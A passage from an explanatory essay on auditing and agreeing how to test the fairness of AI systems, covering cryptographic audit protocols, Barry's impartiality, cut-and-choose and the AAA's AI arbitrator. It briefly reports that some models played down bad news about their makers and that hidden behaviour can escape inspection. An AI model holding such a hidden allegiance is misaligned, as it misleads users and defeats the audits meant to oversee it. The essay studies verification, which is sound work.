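An auditor can also hide which answers it checks. In the protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose, the company and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The company answers all of them and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a random subset, using a cryptographic method that prevents the company from learning which ones. A dishonest company therefore has to alter answers throughout the set to be confident of passing.

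Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers a company would have to alter to hide half of the gap between racial groups in a COMPAS dataset. The auditor examined 1,389 of 2,778 candidate cases. The company would have to alter 39 answers if it knew which cases would be audited, and 156 if it didn't. If the auditor also knew the correct answers to 50 cases, the chance of catching the company rose from 68 to 90 per cent.

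The method works less well when one group is small or the gap is narrow. On a dataset of social media posts, the smaller language group made up 8 per cent of the candidate cases and the gap was under 1 percentage point. With 50 known answers, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent. A company could also behave well on the whole candidate set and badly everywhere else, so the set has to resemble the company's real customers.

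Auditors can also learn more by choosing each question based on the previous answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method that does this for several groups at once and identifies the kinds of cases where the groups are treated most differently. A version of the method still works when the company falsifies some of its answers, as long as the chance of a false answer stays below one half.

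These methods make cheating harder, but each tests only for a particular statistic or kind of manipulation. Cryptographers have proved that some hidden behaviour can escape any feasible inspection.

### Matching claims to evidence

This limit matters most for claims that a system has no hidden allegiance. Tests can reveal an allegiance, as when researchers found that some models played down bad news about the companies that made them. But a system that passes the tests may still have one. If the company has committed to its model, it can't destroy the evidence by replacing the model once someone becomes suspicious.

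A claim to be neutral on the merits of a dispute is harder to verify because people can disagree about what neutrality requires. The two readers of the chatbot's answer on voter identification could inspect every weight in the model and every record of its training and still disagree about whether a neutral answer would mention that recorded impersonation is rare. Before anyone can prove or audit the claim, the readers have to replace it with a narrower one that both accept as a test.

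| Claim | Strongest available verification | What a critic can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The same rule decided every case | A commitment made in advance, with a zero-knowledge proof for each decision or for a random sample | Whether the rule is fair |
| A named attribute has no effect | For a small model, a proof about each person's decision; for a large one, thousands of paired tests on a committed model | Whether other features stand in for the attribute, and what happens on untested inputs |
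| A stated statistic is within a stated bound | A zero-knowledge proof over real decisions; for a model too large for that, an audit of a committed model, with its margin of error | The choice of statistic, bound, labels and people |
| The system has no hidden allegiance | None that can establish it; audits can find some allegiances, and a commitment preserves the evidence | Whether the tests missed something |
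| The system is neutral on the merits | None, unless the parties first agree on a narrower claim to test | What neutrality requires |

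## Agreeing on a procedure before the outcome is known

Two football captains who disagree about which team should have the wind behind it will both accept a coin toss. Parties who disagree about whether an AI system is fair might also agree on a way of judging it, provided they do so before anyone knows the result. Each party then accepts the risk that the result will go against it, which it would not do by approving answers it had already seen.

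### Impartial rules and impartial decisions

The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1995 that people with opposed ideas of a good life can still accept common rules. In his terms, *first-order impartiality* means making decisions without favouring one's own friends, family or cause. *Second-order impartiality* means having rules that people could freely accept on reasonable terms, whatever their position. Barry thought justice requires impartial rules but does not require people to be impartial in everything they do. Most people would accept a rule that lets parents care more for their own children, although a parent who follows it is not impartial among children. Similarly, a campaign chatbot that argues for one party is partial, but rival parties could all accept a rule that lets each of them run one.

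Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, explains how Barry tested rules. Barry imagined people who know their own circumstances and beliefs but also want principles that others with the same aim could accept. They may adopt only rules that nobody could reasonably reject. If a rule benefits 95 per cent at the expense of the other 5 per cent, the 5 per cent can reject it.

John Rawls proposed that people should choose rules from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own talents, wealth, beliefs or place in society, so that they cannot tilt the rules in their own favour. Barry objected that people who do not know their own interests cannot really reach an agreement with one another.

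The veil can settle some disputes about risk scores. In the earlier two-group example, one way to equalise the false positive rates was to wrongly flag another 90 people in group B. Somebody who did not know which group she belonged to would reject this, because it harms 90 people and helps nobody. Another way was to flag fewer people in group A, which would spare about 56 people a wrong flag but miss another 225 who have the outcome. Giving everyone's interests equal weight, she would accept this only if she thought one wrong flag was worse than four missed cases. Two people could disagree about that without either favouring a group.

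Barry's test can also leave disagreements unresolved. Cross reports the philosopher Richard Arneson's objection that the test amounts to telling people to follow whichever rules have the best moral reasons behind them. Cross replies that "reasonable" becomes more definite once people stop insisting that the rules favour their own idea of a good life, because the main consideration left is that everyone has equal moral standing. This is a good reply to a party that wants every chatbot to teach its religion, but it helps less in the COMPAS dispute, where one side can defend equal error rates and the other equal predictive values as ways of treating people as equals.

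Reuben Binns applied a related idea, *public reason*, to algorithmic decisions. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan application and the applicant doesn't accept the bank's explanation, perhaps because she distrusts machine learning or has a different view of fairness. Explaining is a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if hers always do, any applicant can veto even a careful decision. Binns proposed that the bank should have to justify its system by principles that all reasonable people could accept, such as equality of opportunity, and not by contested religious or moral doctrines. He expected citizens to work out the exact principles among themselves. Public reason excludes some justifications, but the bank and the applicant may still need a procedure for choosing between those that remain.

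### Cut-and-choose

One familiar procedure works even when people value things differently. Suppose Clara and David inherit a piece of land, part woodland and part lakeshore, and have equal claims to it. Each divides 100 points between the two parts:

| | Woodland | Lakeshore |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 80 | 20 |
| David | 40 | 60 |

Clara cuts the land into two pieces and David chooses one. She does not know which he will take, so she makes the pieces equal by her own valuation. The first piece, five-eighths of the woodland, is worth 50 points to her. The second, the rest of the woodland and all the lakeshore, is worth 30 + 20 = 50. To David, the first piece is worth 25 points and the second is worth 15 + 60 = 75, so he takes the second.

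Clara is guaranteed 50 points whatever David does, and David is guaranteed at least 50 however she cuts, because two pieces that total 100 cannot both be worth less than 50 to him. They do not have to agree on what the land is worth or trust each other.

The two roles are not equally good. If David had made the cut in the same way, he would have received 50 points and Clara about 83, so they might toss a coin to decide who cuts. A cutter who knows the other's tastes can also exploit them. If Clara knew David's valuations, she could offer him 85 per cent of the lakeshore, worth 51 points to him, just over half, and keep land worth 83 to her. But the procedure assumes that they have equal claims, so it would not satisfy David if he believed that the whole estate was his.

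### What carries over to an AI system

Nobody can cut a verdict on an AI system in two. If an evaluator finds that a chatbot is slanted, the people who called it fair may get nothing they wanted, so no procedure can promise each side half. But each side can still protect itself by its own choices. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot treats supporters and opponents of voter identification laws alike. Before any testing, it agrees on these rules with a group from each side:

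- Each group writes 100 test questions.
- The groups take turns to strike names from a list of seven possible evaluators until one remains.
- The groups settle what counts as a fair answer, and the chatbot passes only if at least 90 answers on each list meet that criterion.
- A coin toss decides who strikes first, and settles any answer that the evaluator finds too close to call.

The strikes come closest to cut-and-choose. Each group can strike the three candidates it trusts least, so the remaining evaluator must be among its top four, even if the two groups rank the candidates in opposite orders.

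Each group can test for the slant it suspects by writing its own questions. These can be as partisan as the group likes, as long as the rules are impartial. Barry similarly kept controversial ideas of the good out of constitutional design but allowed them to influence votes, according to Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity*. A group that wanted the chatbot to fail might write questions that no answer could satisfy, so the company also needs a chance to object to questions before testing starts.

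The threshold has to apply to each list separately. If the chatbot answered 95 per cent of the supporters' questions fairly but only 80 per cent of the opponents', it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching 90 fair answers on both lists. It would pass about one time in six if the rule required only 180 fair answers out of the combined 200. A chatbot that answered 95 per cent of both groups' questions fairly would pass the stricter rule about 98 per cent of the time.

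Fixing the criterion in advance stops each side from picking whichever definition suits the results, as both sides could after the rerun of the Washington Post's test. A cryptographic commitment would also stop the company from changing the chatbot after the agreement.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends some of the same rules for independent evaluators of AI systems. Evaluators would record their questions and methods before testing and justify any later change. An independent fund would assign them. A company could challenge an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it could not pick its own, because evaluators who depend on repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, a bank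 that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

An evaluator who owns shares in an AI company can declare them and step aside. Kalkar and colleagues consider political and ideological conflicts of interest harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and call for more research on how they influence evaluators. They also warn that today's small pool of evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies, so its members may hold a narrow range of views.

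Strikes are a partial remedy, because a group can remove someone whose views it fears without having to prove bias. They work only if the list is varied. If all seven candidates share an outlook that one group distrusts, that group's fourth choice may be no better than its seventh. Strikes also favour candidates who have never spoken publicly about the dispute, but who may simply have hidden their views.

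### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Some parties can already agree in advance to let an AI system help decide their dispute. In arbitration, parties accept a private decision-maker in place of a court. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, launched an "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone.

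The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both parties to consent. If the party facing the claim declines, the case goes to ordinary arbitration and the claimant gets back the $2,500 fee. If both agree, the case proceeds as follows:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence.
2. The system summarises their claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties comment on the summaries.
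3. The system drafts an award with brief reasons.
4. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the final award.

The parties can therefore correct the system if it misreads a claim. But they do not see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. So a losing party cannot tell how much the human arbitrator changed the draft, if at all.

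The system also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes that arbitrator and the system picks another. The rules do not give the parties a list to strike names from.

The results on the association's page are savings of 20 to 25 per cent in time and 35 to 45 per cent in cost. In October 2025, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave similar figures from early testing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The early figures therefore cannot have come from completed cases.

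None of these figures shows whether the system is impartial. The American Arbitration Association says in *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* that it monitors the system's outcomes against those of experienced human arbitrators, but it gives no numbers. The system reportedly learned from more than 1,500 of the association's past construction awards. The law firm Hahn Loeser asks in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* which cases these were and who won them. A contractor deciding whether to consent would learn more if the association published how often the system and human arbitrators each sided with contractors on the same case files.

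Without such figures, the contractor has to rely on the association's reputation, and a reputation for fairness may not carry over to an AI system. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 Germans about a rental dispute that an AI system settles without a human judge. Respondents' average agreement that the benefits of such a system outweigh the risks was 3.28 on a five-point scale, where 5 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.31 points higher for each extra point, also on a five-point scale, in how fair they considered AI. Their views on the fairness of the German legal system made no detectable difference. The survey concerned courts, not arbitration, and all the factors measured explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in answers.

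The respondents also disagreed about whether AI would be neutral. Some thought it incorruptible, while others feared that one party could manipulate it with false information. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that, for now, providers should offer legal AI alongside existing services. That would also make consent more meaningful, since a party can refuse AI only if another service is available. The survey did not test whether people who had agreed to an AI procedure would accept losing under it.

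### Whether the agreement binds

A weak party may agree to a procedure because it has no real choice. Employers can make arbitration a condition of a job, and someone who needs the work will sign. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that workers' lawyers already see employment arbitration as tilted towards employers, and that the association expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes. Barry would answer that a signature is not enough, because the weaker party could reasonably reject terms that it accepted only out of weakness. In practice, much depends on what a party would lose by refusing. The association's present rules let a party decline after a dispute has begun, which protects it better than a clause in an employment contract would. Giving each side the same number of strikes and test questions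 also helps, although a rich group can still hire better people to write its questions.

A party that freely agreed to a procedure may change its mind after losing. Courts deal with this by separating complaints about the result from complaints about the procedure. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in a healthcare dispute because he had relied on nonexistent legal authorities that an AI tool had apparently invented. The losing side had also argued that the award was wrong in law, but the court refused to annul it on that ground, as Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains. The test was whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure that the parties chose, according to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the judge told the parties to choose a new arbitrator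 within 60 days instead of deciding the dispute himself.

No court can make a partisan accept the result of a chatbot test, but if her group wrote half the questions and vetoed three evaluators, she will find it hard to convince anyone else that the company rigged the test. Sometimes the losing side will have a valid objection because the agreed criterion missed something nobody foresaw. The parties can allow for this by agreeing in advance on the grounds for reopening a result.

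Most people affected by a system will never have agreed to its use or to how it is tested. Defendants do not choose the risk score that a court uses, and two large political parties could agree on a test that ignores all the small ones. An agreement cannot bind these outsiders, but it can give them evidence. A voter who belongs to neither party learns that people with opposed interests had a fair chance to find a slant and did not find one. A public authority would still need a justification that she could not reasonably reject in order to impose the system on her. The authority could also let any group above a certain size add its own questions to the test.

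Agreeing on a procedure can also lead to an infinite regress, because parties who disagree about the procedure need another one to choose it, and may disagree about that one too. In the arbitration case, the association wrote the rules, has sole authority to interpret them, keeps the roster, and runs the system that picks the arbitrator. Someone who distrusts the association can refuse to take part, but has little recourse after agreeing. American courts can overturn an award for reasons such as bias or misconduct, but they generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning.

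The regress stops once both parties accept some step, even if they accept it for different reasons. They are most likely to accept steps that would be the same if the parties swapped places, such as a coin toss or an equal number of strikes. They may still reject these, as the slow start of the AI arbitrator suggests.

Parties find it hardest to agree on a procedure when they can predict which side it will favour. If base rates differ, for example, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer know that equal predictive values will mean unequal error rates. Choosing the criterion is then almost the same as choosing the verdict, so they will argue about it just as fiercely. Under Rawls's veil of ignorance, they would imagine that they do not know which side they are on, but they do know. When a chatbot is tested on new questions, the ignorance can be real, because neither side knows how the chatbot will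 answer.

### Where agreement can do more than disclosure

When a company publishes a test that it designed, a critic can always object that she would have designed a different one. That objection is much weaker if she helped design the test, and she has also said in advance what would change her mind. Disclosure alone doesn't require that commitment, because she can read every document without saying what she would accept as fair.

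Agreeing on a procedure in advance is most useful when neither side is sure of the result and either can easily refuse. The two readers of the chatbot's answer on voter identification might agree, before seeing any more answers, that each answer should include the official figures most relevant to each side's case. The supporter of identification laws could then no longer treat the sentence about the rarity of impersonation as a sign of bias, and he could check that the chatbot also included figures that help his side. If the readers couldn't agree on a rule about statistics, they could instead test whether the chatbot argues each side's case equally well. The company could then answer one accusation of bias with a result both readers had agreed to accept, although they would still disagree about the sentence.
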